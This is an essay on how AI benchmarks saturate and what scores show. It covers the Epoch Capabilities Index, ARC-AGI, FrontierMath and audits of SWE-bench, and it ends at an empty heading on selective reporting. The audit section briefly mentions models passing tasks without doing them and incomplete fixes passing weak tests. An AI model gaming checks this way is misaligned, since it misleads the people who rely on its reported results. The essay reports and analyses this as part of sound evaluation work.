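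On the Epoch AI podcast, Burnham recalls a list of five conditions for AGI, one of which was a nearly perfect score on such a test. The forecasting site Metaculus used a similar list for its question about the first "weakly general AI". To qualify, a single unified system must pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. It must also score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd test, reach the 75th percentile of students on the math section of the SAT, and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen in less than 100 hours of play.

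A full score on Winograd schemas alone does not show general intelligence, because a model can resolve pronouns well and still be unable to plan a week's work. The Metaculus list is a stricter test because one system has to do everything on it. Even so, most of its items test skill at a known type of task. Only the video game, which limits playing time, comes close to Chollet's idea of intelligence as how quickly a system learns something new. Someone who accepts his definition could remain unimpressed by a system that met the other three conditions.

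Burnham views this history more favourably. He thinks AI passing the Winograd test was a meaningful sign that computers could use language flexibly, and that one large obstacle to their usefulness had mostly gone. Adamczewski objected that if AI had stopped improving at that point, it would not have had much impact on the world. Burnham partly disagreed, arguing that even if progress had ended with models at the level of GPT-4, companies would have spent years finding uses for them. He does count chess as a failed marker, because Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 without being general in any sense.

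He argues more broadly that saturation is itself a finding. Suppose a team spends four months building a benchmark and the newest model gets everything right on the day of release. The disappointed team has still learned that models can do something it had thought hard, and it can now make a definite claim where there was only a vague impression that AI had improved. Something similar happened with MirrorCode. Adamczewski meant it to be very hard, but models could already do many of the early tasks before it came out.

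I would put more weight on the record of surprise than on the score.

When models saturate a benchmark sooner than its makers expected, that is evidence that the makers' understanding of AI was out of date, even if the benchmark's tasks turn out to matter little.

### A flat line is not stalled progress

Scores that level off near 100% do not show whether models are still improving. The ceiling calculation shows why scores can flatten even while models improve, as happened with GSM8K after 2023. But a test that can no longer register a difference would produce similar scores whether models were improving quickly or not at all, so a forecaster needs other evidence.

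Scores can also stay nearly flat when a test is too hard. In the formula above, when ability rises from 2 to 4, the score on a test of difficulty 8 rises only from 0.2% to 1.8%, which most people would read as continued failure. Very hard tests are therefore poor at showing early progress, and when scores finally rise, the change can look more sudden than it was.

### Joining benchmarks into one scale

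If every test is informative only over a limited range, one remedy is to combine many tests that cover different ranges. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper that Google DeepMind funded.

The index uses the formula from the start of this section with one addition. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

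score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*ᵦ(*C*ₘ − *D*ᵦ)))

where *C*ₘ is the model's capability, *D*ᵦ is the benchmark's difficulty and *α*ᵦ is its slope. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's example compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark of equal difficulty. A model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope, and about 35 on WeirdML. The steep test separates similar models well but saturates soon after it starts to move.

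A computer estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for the values that best fit the published scores. Models scored on several benchmarks link those benchmarks. In Epoch AI's table of three mathematics benchmarks, Meta's Llama 2 has a GSM8K score and GPT-5 has a contest score, but neither has both. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on the contest, which shows how much harder the contest is. With enough such links, Llama 2 and GPT-5 can be placed on one scale even though they have no test in common.

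Epoch AI's launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, described the index as "saturation-proof", but that is true only while somebody keeps supplying harder tests. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, after adjusting all benchmarks to a common range. If a future model scored above 90% on everything, it could not enter the index until Epoch AI added new benchmarks.

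Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The table in Epoch AI's guide to reading the index, which ends in September 2025, gives these values for models that led it when they came out:

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |

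The best score rose by about four points in the fifteen months after GPT-4 and by twenty in the next fourteen. This contrast probably overstates the acceleration, because GPT-4 was unusually far ahead of its time, which makes the following year look slow. No other company's model in the table from that spring came within thirteen points of it. Still, the index appears to have started rising faster around the middle of 2024, shortly before companies released the first models that reason at length before they answer.

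### The objection about units

That counts as faster progress only if a point on the index always stands for the same amount of ability. Lizka (2026) argues in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that most benchmark scores have no natural units. A benchmark is usually a mix of tasks, and its makers could have included more at one level of difficulty than at another, so a ten-point gain early on may reflect a very different amount of improvement from a ten-point gain later. Scores can still help to rank models or show that one has passed a milestone, but they are a poor basis for saying that AI is halfway to some goal or that progress has doubled in speed.

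Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, extends the objection to combined indices. Degrees Celsius have equal intervals, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20 to 30. The ECI looks like a thermometer, but its intervals come from the choice of formula. This is easy to check with the simple version. Replace each ability by *A* = *e*^ability and each difficulty by *D* = *e*^difficulty, and the formula becomes

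success = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

Both scales predict exactly the same score for every model on every test, so no test result could show which is right. Going from 4 to 6 is as large a step as going from 2 to 4 on the first scale, but more than seven times as large on the second. A forecaster would therefore see steady growth on the first scale and rapidly accelerating growth on the second.

METR measures time horizons in minutes, which are a real unit of task length but not necessarily of intelligence. Lewis thinks using them only shifts the difficulty to working out how task length relates to ability. In the figures Lewis uses, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If ability were proportional to the horizon, that single update would have added more ability than the entire history of AI before it, which hardly anyone believes.

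Lewis also offers an alternative explanation for the 2024 acceleration. Many benchmarks released from that year on test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which the new reasoning models did best. As those tests entered the index, its measure of general capability may have tilted towards the strengths of the newest models. Newer benchmarks also have slopes about one and a half times as steep as older ones, on average. Epoch AI had looked for the acceleration in other measures and found it in a set of mathematics benchmarks and in time horizons, but not in WeirdML. Lewis suspects that the measures that showed it share the same distortion, but admits that the evidence is far from conclusive. The acceleration may well have been real, but the index alone cannot establish it.

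A separate dispute is whether one scale is enough. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, so no single order of difficulty suits both, and it fits four abilities instead of one. This matters to anyone who wants to mark "human level" on the index and read off a date, because the scale might order the models well and still have no sensible place for a person.

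Given these objections, the ECI is informative mostly about how models rank. A model with a much higher ECI is very likely better at the kinds of tasks in the benchmarks. Epoch AI itself calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it into expected scores on particular tests. That is a sensible way to use it, because somebody can check a claim that a model should solve three-quarters of a set of contest problems.

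### Looking at how models solve easy questions

A saturated test may still provide information that the score leaves out. The transcript of a model's answer includes its reasoning, messages and tool use. Two models can both reach the right answer, one directly and the other after a dozen mistakes. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tested whether such differences predict how models do on harder questions.

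The researchers grouped past model releases into half-year periods. For each period, they built a saturated set from the questions that the previous period's three strongest models had all answered correctly. They then collected newer models' transcripts on those questions, kept only the ones with correct answers, and used them to try to predict each model's ability on the remaining, harder questions. Since every answer in the sample was correct, the predictions could not rely on differences in score.

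In the best method, a language model compared two transcripts at a time and judged which came from the more capable model. Across 16 models, this method's average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline with no access to transcripts. Methods that used the length and style of the text, or scored one transcript at a time, did not reliably beat the baseline overall.

The baseline was weak, however, because it assigned every new model the average ability of the previous period's models and so allowed for no progress. A forecaster who extended the recent trend might have beaten it without reading any transcripts. The judge's advantage was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity, where models work through many steps with tools. In science and mathematics, its errors were lower on average, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

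Hiding the models' reasoning made the judge's errors three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science. This is a problem for outsiders, because companies often keep the reasoning of their best models private. With the reasoning hidden, the method still beat the baseline on all six closed models the researchers tried, but they tested this only on coding.

Its worst failure came in early 2025, with the first wave of reasoning models. Judges that had only older models for comparison badly underestimated the new models' ability in mathematics. The average squared error was 6.20 for five reasoning models, compared with 0.24 for three models of the older type. Removing the reasoning text from the transcripts reduced the error only to 3.37. Judges familiar with skill as it appeared in 2024 transcripts did not recognise it in a new form, when forecasters would most have wanted a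 warning.

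## Hard tests designed to resist saturation

People who write hard tests know that models will probably score well on them eventually, and they have tried different ways to delay this. Some use research-level math problems or questions that only specialists can answer. Others look for puzzles that ordinary people can solve but that no model has been trained on. The results of these tests show how long each approach lasted and how much a high score meant.

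### Specialist questions and research mathematics

GPQA, which dates from late 2023, is a set of graduate-level science questions intended to be "Google-proof", so that a person with full access to the web still could not look up the answer. A chemistry question might describe a series of reactions and ask which of several very similar molecules they produce. Experts reviewed one another's questions and also tried those from other fields, which showed that the chemistry questions were hard for physicists.

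All this work kept GPQA Diamond from saturating for about two years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the score of the experts who validated the test at 81.2%, which o3 was the first model to beat, in late 2024. Three months earlier, OpenAI's o1 had beaten the other common figure for specialists, about 70%, so the date on which AI reached "human level" depends on which expert score is used. The best score reached 93% in 2025. On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham dates real saturation to that winter. He credits the costly review process for the delay, since some mathematics tests were saturated as soon as o1 appeared.

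Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,700 questions from dozens of academic subjects. Some are multiple-choice, others need a short exact answer, and a few include an image. One published example asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The best score rose from under 10% to 38.3% in a year, according to Stanford HAI. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the guide to a widely used ranking of models, now lists both this exam and GPQA Diamond as legacy tests. The current ranking uses HLE-Diamond instead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on it in November 2026, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

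FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath, started in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems. One sample problem from the wider set is to find a polynomial of degree 19 that meets several conditions, then compute its value at 19. Finding the polynomial takes specialised algebra, but the answer is a single whole number, too large to guess, that a program can check instantly. The best model solved about 5% of Tier 4 at launch, according to "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (September 2026) by the Chinese outlet QbitAI. That month, OpenAI reported a score of 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*, which amounts to missing one of the 43 problems left after Epoch AI had corrected errors in the set. QbitAI reports that the model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

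The hardest questions resisted saturation for fourteen months, while GPQA's easier ones had resisted it for two years. A question's difficulty for people was a poor predictor of how long it would stay difficult for models.

### Puzzles that people can solve

Each of Chollet's original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows two to six pairs of small coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Loose blocks might drop to the bottom, or everything except the largest shape might disappear. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembered answers are not much use. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the format but is much harder for AI. In April 2025, ARC Prize reported that o3 on a medium setting scored 53% on the first version and 3% on the second.

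ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. In one, the player moves through a maze with guards and patrols. The player has to experiment to learn the controls, the rules and what counts as winning, and then plan a route.

ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that about 500 members of the public played the ARC-AGI-3 games before the launch. It did not select them for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished. The benchmark measures both whether a system finishes and how many actions it needs. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* contrasts this with the first two versions, which it says measured "passive fluid intelligence".

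| Test | Earlier scores | Latest score |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 78% (o1, September 2024); 88% (o3, December 2024) | 93% (2025) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | under 10% (2024) | 38% (2025) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 98% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 53% (o3, April 2025); 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, early 2026) | 98.5% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, April 2025); 85% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
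| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026); 30% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026); 63% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 70% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |

The November scores come from ARC Prize, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Those in the last row were measured with ARC Prize's standard testing software. With OpenAI's memory management features, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

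### How good is the case for ARC-AGI?

ARC-AGI has the best claim of all the hard tests to measure general intelligence. A model may answer the hummingbird question correctly because its training data included the relevant anatomy paper, and a developer can raise the score on such questions by adding more papers. The ARC puzzles require almost no knowledge, and each one requires the solver to learn something new. If a model fails a puzzle that an untrained person can solve, the cause seems to be a missing ability rather than missing knowledge.

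In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games, even though the company said it had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the poor result puzzled the model's developers, who blamed much of it on the testing software.

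The ARC-AGI-2 tasks are easy for people only in a limited sense. At least two people solved each task within two attempts, but the average person scored about 60%. The best models now score well above that.

GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 looks like real learning. With OpenAI's memory features, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize also examined how it played and found that it kept notes in a shorthand it devised on the spot, recording where objects were, what the rules seemed to be and which moves to make next. In a separate setup that let it write code, it built a maze solver for the game with the patrols, added a model of how the patrols moved, and checked its predictions against what happened. These records are stronger evidence of skill acquisition than the score, because a model that had memorised similar games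 would have had less need to build anything.

Other results suggest that a high ARC score can be weak evidence of general intelligence. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with only 75 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while frontier models have many billions. The company trained it from scratch on ARC data alone, and it solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks but only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. For ARC-AGI-1, training and answering took a little over four hours on one chip. These are the company's own figures, and public tasks are a weaker test than hidden ones. Even so, a program that has seen only coloured grids is not generally intelligent by any current definition.

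Developers may also have prepared their models for the puzzles. On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham says ARC-AGI became "a bit bench-maxed". He prefers tests that attract less attention, such as Epoch AI's set of chess puzzles. A general reasoner that can solve very hard mathematics should also be able to solve chess puzzles, but progress on these has been halting, presumably because companies care less about them. Burnham also likes the idea of testing models on whichever video game has just become popular. Adamczewski doubts that this would settle much, since a model might learn new games quickly and still do poorly as an office temp.

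### A moved goal or a better instrument

ARC Prize called the September results a major milestone and evidence of meaningful progress, but it did not call GPT-6 Astra AGI. Its definition requires an AGI to be able to learn everything people can, with no more experience than they need. ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which makes them much simpler than the real world. The organisation is already working on what comes next, including tests of open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI.

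To a sceptic, this looks like moving the goal. ARC Prize says its benchmarks measure the remaining gap between AI and AGI, but it builds each version from tasks that current systems fail, so scores will start low however capable the models have become. If passing never counts as success, the series can show only that AGI has not arrived. The complaint would be stronger if a later version tested innovation, as one may. Most people can solve a grid puzzle, but very few have produced a major innovation, so such a test might exclude most humans from general intelligence.

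ARC Prize can reply that its definition has stayed close to Chollet's since 2019 and that only the test has changed. It said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a full score would not prove AGI, so it did not add that caveat after systems scored well. The Cognizant result also supports this reply. Specialised training could produce a good score on the first version without general ability, and the second version made that much harder. Stanford HAI likewise describes ARC-AGI as a test of a specific form of abstraction, despite its name.

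One model's scores across versions support the view that the earlier tests were faulty. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and 77% on ARC-AGI-2, but under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch. A system with a general ability to learn new tasks should have done better on ARC-AGI-3, even allowing for the unhelpful testing software. The sceptic is still right that ARC Prize ought to say in advance what result would persuade it. A fair condition might be a high score on a new version on the day of its release, before anyone could have trained for it. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% on ARC-AGI-3 would not meet that condition, because it came eight months after the launch.

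### Burnham's recipe

By May 2026, Burnham considered the usual way of writing reasoning tests obsolete. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes these tests as text-only, easy to grade, and made of tasks that expert humans can do in several hours. Those features make a test cheap, but models now do well at most tests that have all of them. Burnham recommends giving up at least one of these features.

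Adding pictures is perhaps the easiest change. At a staff retreat, Burnham and his colleagues laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, labelled them and gave models the instruction manual. The models had to name the step that first used each part. The best models got about 40% right, while people seemed able to do the task in well under half an hour.

Longer tasks also leave room for harder tests, though perhaps less than one would expect. Some tests fill a model's input with a huge amount of text and require it to keep track of everything. On one of these, Claude Mythos scored 80% when no earlier model had reached 40%. Burnham suggests using long runs of a card game such as *Magic: The Gathering* instead. People get better at a game by playing it many times, and he thinks the existing evidence on whether AI systems can do the same is mostly negative, but patchy.

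Another option is to set tasks that can't be graded with an answer key. This takes more work because people have to judge the output, but people in many professions already judge one another's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria they used for the contestants. Burnham would like AI systems to enter short-story competitions, submit articles to law reviews and compete for best-paper awards at conferences. Such tests would narrow the gap between hard benchmarks and everyday usefulness, since an article accepted by a law review is both a good result on a hard test and useful work. But they would be too slow to run on every new model within a day of its release.

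### Tests without a human ceiling

The most ambitious way to follow the recipe is to set tasks that no human expert has managed. FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, but whose solutions a computer can check. For example, a problem might be to find a mathematical object with certain properties, which could take years, while checking that an object has them could take seconds. Each contributor writes a checking program, and Burnham reviews every problem.

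The percentage solved matters less on such a set than on an ordinary test, because each problem is informative on its own. Solving even one would be a contribution to mathematics that some mathematician had wanted, so the task's value doesn't depend on its resemblance to other valuable work. However, requiring automatic checking excludes a great deal of mathematics, including most work that consists of finding a new concept or asking a better question. Burnham himself calls the requirements somewhat unnatural. A model could solve many of these problems without being able to run a research programme.

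Optimisation tasks can also track performance beyond the human level. Epoch AI gives the example of AlgoTune, which measures how much AI systems can speed up numerical programs. A model that matches any human record can still improve on it, so the score continues to distinguish better systems from worse ones.

MirrorCode, the test in which models recreate existing programs, can instead be made harder by choosing larger programs. Existing programs range from a few lines of code to tens of millions. In early experiments that Adamczewski describes on the Epoch AI podcast, the best systems could fairly reliably handle all but the hardest tasks, which involved programs of around 100,000 lines, such as Apple's programming language Pkl. The systems made substantial progress on these but had not finished after using up to a billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Adamczewski's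 best guess was that they would succeed with more tokens.

Adamczewski is less sure about the very largest projects. He finds it almost shocking to imagine an AI rebuilding something that took hundreds of people many years, but he has been surprised before. In one relevant experiment, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, tried to have AI write a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Adamczewski has the impression that Carlini stopped when the system's attempts at optimisation began to introduce bugs.

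If AI systems solve every task up to some size, MirrorCode will still show how large a precisely specified program they can build. That claim is more modest than ARC Prize's and much easier to defend. The test can't show whether a system would have known what to build without the specification.

### Failures of common sense

As scores on the hardest tests rose, people kept finding simple questions that models got wrong. One question asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby carwash to get the car cleaned. Some models have recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Burnham also has a favourite question from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got wrong in 2026, though people get it wrong too.

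He compares these mistakes to human cognitive biases that lead people to answer too quickly and miss an obvious fact. The mistakes seem to be getting rarer. SimpleBench tries to test for them systematically, and the best models came close to the average human score on it over about eighteen months. Burnham thinks such questions are useful for rebutting claims that AI never errs, but have limited practical importance because a model that makes this kind of mistake in a longer task will often notice it.

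Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) take the failures more seriously. *Humanity’s First Exam* contains 544 elementary questions, some with images. One has a picture of coffee mugs, and the model must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered them repeatedly. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but on average they were consistently right, across repeated attempts and all four variants, in only 86% of the groups.

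The exam makes failures look more common than they are, because the researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had answered wrong. They also looked for questions where a failure would seem absurd. The pattern of errors is still informative. The five best models could solve something in every group, so the usual problem was unreliability rather than complete inability. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* adds that models had improved significantly on the exam over the previous six months.

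Reading a clock is another visual task that most people find easy. On ClockBench, people read 90% of the clocks correctly, while the best model read 51% correctly in March 2026. Stanford HAI reports that when the models were wrong, their median error was between one and three hours, compared with three minutes for people. In a separate experiment, researchers trained models on 5,000 artificial clock images. The models got better at familiar clock faces but not at photographs or distorted dials. Under Chollet's definition, this kind of failure to generalise counts against a system's intelligence.

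An isolated failure is much weaker evidence than results from sets of questions with repeated attempts, like those of Kelly and colleagues. In 2025, a forum user reported that OpenAI's o4-mini could not play hangman. It had chosen "butterfly" and then denied that the word contained a B. Another user tried the same game and had no problems. The first user could conclude that the model was unreliable at hangman, but one failure, like one brilliant answer, gives little basis for a conclusion about general intelligence.

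Whether the remaining mistakes matter depends on how often systems correct them at work. Burnham expects systems to do this fairly well, but in the desktop tests described earlier, agents recovered from only 55% of their errors.

### What forecasters expected

The people who know these tests best have often underestimated the models. Before ARC-AGI-3 came out, ARC Prize expected AI to remain less efficient than people in its use of actions, because even a system that finished the games might need far more exploration than a person. The results were closer to all or nothing. Once a frontier model understood how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as people do. Adamczewski also underestimated the models when he planned MirrorCode's early tasks.

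Outside experts have erred in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI specialists and people with strong forecasting records. Its report "What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research..." (2026) says that recent benchmark performance suggests the median expert in its survey is substantially underestimating progress. Someone who relies on expert forecasts of scores should therefore probably assume earlier dates. The correction should vary by test, since models still read clocks badly long after they had outscored human experts on GPQA.

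It is harder to know what the errors imply about when AGI will arrive. In April 2025, one forum writer took o3's 3% on ARC-AGI-2 as clear evidence that the best models were far from human-level general intelligence. The writer recommended the ARC leaderboard as the best available measure of progress and predicted that models would be only somewhat better in two years. Within ten months, the top score on that leaderboard was 85%.

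The prediction about pace was badly wrong by the measure the writer chose. But the writer had also said from the start that failing ARC-AGI-2 showed a system was not AGI, and that passing it would not be enough to show that a system was AGI. On that view, the rise to 95.8% removed one reason to think AGI was far away but gave no reason to think it had arrived. To predict a date, a forecaster still has to estimate how many other obstacles remain, and ARC Prize's experience suggests that people are not good at identifying them in advance.

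## Audits of benchmarks: leaked answers, faulty questions and gaming

When models do better than forecasters expected, the forecasters may have underestimated them, or the scores may be too high. A model may have seen the answers in training, or passed a task without doing it. A company may have published only its best result. Scores can also be too low if a test marks right answers wrong. Audits in 2025 and 2026 found all of these problems in benchmarks used to track progress.

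### Faulty questions

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair real software. The model gets a description of a reported problem and the project's code from before the fix. It has to write its own fix, and hidden tests check whether that works without breaking anything else. Many tasks in the original 2023 version were unfair, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

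By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test were responsible for the slow progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 (59.4%). One task's hidden tests require a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a fix that does the same job under another name fails. Another task's tests check for three bugs, though its description covers only one.

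Like errors in an answer key, tests that reject correct work lower the highest score a model can earn honestly, without guessing what the faulty tests require. If they affect a share *f* of the tasks, that score is 1 − *f*. In Verified, they affect 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, so the highest honest score is about 83.6%. This counts only faults in the audited tasks, but o3 could consistently pass the unaudited tasks, so any faults in those did not make them impossible.

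The same arithmetic makes the six-month slowdown look different. If a model scores *s* and passes none of the faulty tasks, it has solved *s*/(1 − *f*) of the sound ones. On that assumption, the best models went from 90% of the sound tasks to 97%, cutting their failure rate on those tasks by more than two-thirds. But the assumption is too generous, because OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible. If a model with a score of 80.9% had passed 31 faulty tasks, it would have solved only 89% of the sound ones.

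OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that test too and withdrew its recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents examined these in depth, a researcher made the final decisions, and this review found 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). Human engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken (34.1%). The true share could be higher, since nobody examined the other 445 tasks as closely.

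The ceiling for Pro is harder to calculate because some of its faults make tasks easier, as when the hidden tests check too little and an incomplete fix passes. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark. Excluding those tasks, about 25% of the benchmark would reject good work, so the highest score possible without cheating is near 75%, or near 77% by the agents' figures. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about a separate audit of the full set, estimates that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable, for a ceiling between 76% and 85%. The record of 80.3% is therefore suspicious, but it could have been achieved without cheating.

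FrontierMath had even more errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released a month later, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Earlier human checks had suggested that only about one problem in 20 needed correcting, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article from the consultancy Digital Applied.

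In Tier 4, the hardest part, 19 of the original 50 problems needed correction or removal. If every error made a right answer count as wrong, the highest score possible with correct answers was 62%. GPT-5.2 Pro set a Tier 4 record of 31% in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. The model may have solved about half of the problems without errors, although a forecaster would naturally have concluded from its score that more than two-thirds of Tier 4 was still beyond AI.

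Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the correction raised all models' scores but left their ranking largely unchanged. Digital Applied reports that the same model, GPT-5.5, scored about 35% on Tier 4 before the correction and 72.5% after. These figures come from different testers and have wide margins of error, so the exact size of the jump is uncertain.

| Test | Share of tasks that reject good answers | Highest honest score | High score reported |
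|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 16% | 84% | 93.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro (OpenAI's audit) | 23–25% | 75–77% | 80.3% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, uncorrected | up to 38% | 62% or more | 48% |

A Google system scored the 48%, the highest result on the uncorrected set in Digital Applied's list. It ran without the computing limits applied to other models.

### Leaked answers

A model cannot exceed the honest ceiling through better programming alone, so a higher score suggests that it had another source of information. For example, if a model supplies a function name that does not appear in its task, it may have seen the official fix.

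Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, or about 470 of the 500 tasks, according to *Section 6*, an outside summary of part of the company's report on the model. Even if Mythos solved all 418 sound tasks, it must also have passed at least 51 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers found faulty.

One participant in a forum discussion, *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, had not been sure that a score of 93.9% was possible. This person had a method for converting SWE-bench scores into time horizons but had never published it, because nobody knew the test's real ceiling. By that method, the rise from Claude Opus 4.6's 80.8% to 93.9% raised the 50% time horizon from 6 hours to 34. But about ten of those thirteen points are above the highest score a model could get without leaked answers, so most of the apparent gain could be due to leaks.

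There are more innocent explanations. Some of the tasks judged faulty may just be extremely difficult, and a good programmer can sometimes guess a name from the conventions in the surrounding code. The engineers may also have judged the tasks too strictly. In other cases, it is unclear what counts as a leak. One task required a parameter called `edit_only` that its description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a recollection that Django, the software in question, had added this parameter in about version 4.1. The model could have learned this from public release notes without seeing the benchmark. Even so, it passed because it had learned the project's history, which would not help it write a feature that nobody had written before.

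OpenAI also looked for leaks directly. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, adapting its approach based on what worked. Gemini needed only a task's identification number to reproduce details of the problem and the exact pattern in the official fix. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Models from all three companies had been exposed to at least some of the material. OpenAI published selected examples but no estimate of what each model would have scored without that exposure.

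According to *Section 6*, Anthropic used a Claude-based checker to estimate how likely it was that solutions were memorised, then recalculated the scores with stricter and looser cut-offs. The scores stayed about the same, and Mythos kept its lead. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the checker may miss subtler leaks. For example, a model that remembers only a function's name and writes the code itself produces code that does not look copied.

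Another way to test for leaks is to write new questions like the old ones. In 2024, Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with a private set called GSM1k. Some models did up to eight percentage points worse on the new questions, but the leading ones showed little sign of having memorised the old set. Later that year, Apple published GSM-Symbolic, which changed the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. In one variation, adding a sentence that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer lowered accuracy by as much as 65%. These studies exposed weaknesses in the models of the time, but their figures are weak evidence about current ones.

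Newer work of this kind has found less to worry about. Anthropic found that its training data contained most of the question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv, a test about charts in scientific papers. *Benchmark Contamination*, from the same outside summary, describes how the company checked for memorisation with 100 rewritten questions. Mythos scored 85.1% on these and 83.2% on the originals, and the other models also did slightly better on the new ones. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of about seven points, so a small benefit from memorisation could have gone unnoticed, but a large one is unlikely unless the rewritten questions were much easier. Anthropic left out its results on MMMU-Pro, a test with images, because many of the images were in its training data and it could not easily write equally hard replacements.

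Comparing benchmarks gives another rough estimate of how much leaked answers inflate scores. *How good is Mythos?* finds the model about three months ahead of the trend on SWE-bench Pro, where the essay's author worries about memorisation, and a month or two ahead on many other high-quality tests. If leaked answers explain the whole difference, they add a month or two of apparent progress, but Mythos may instead be better at programming than at other things.

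### Selective reporting

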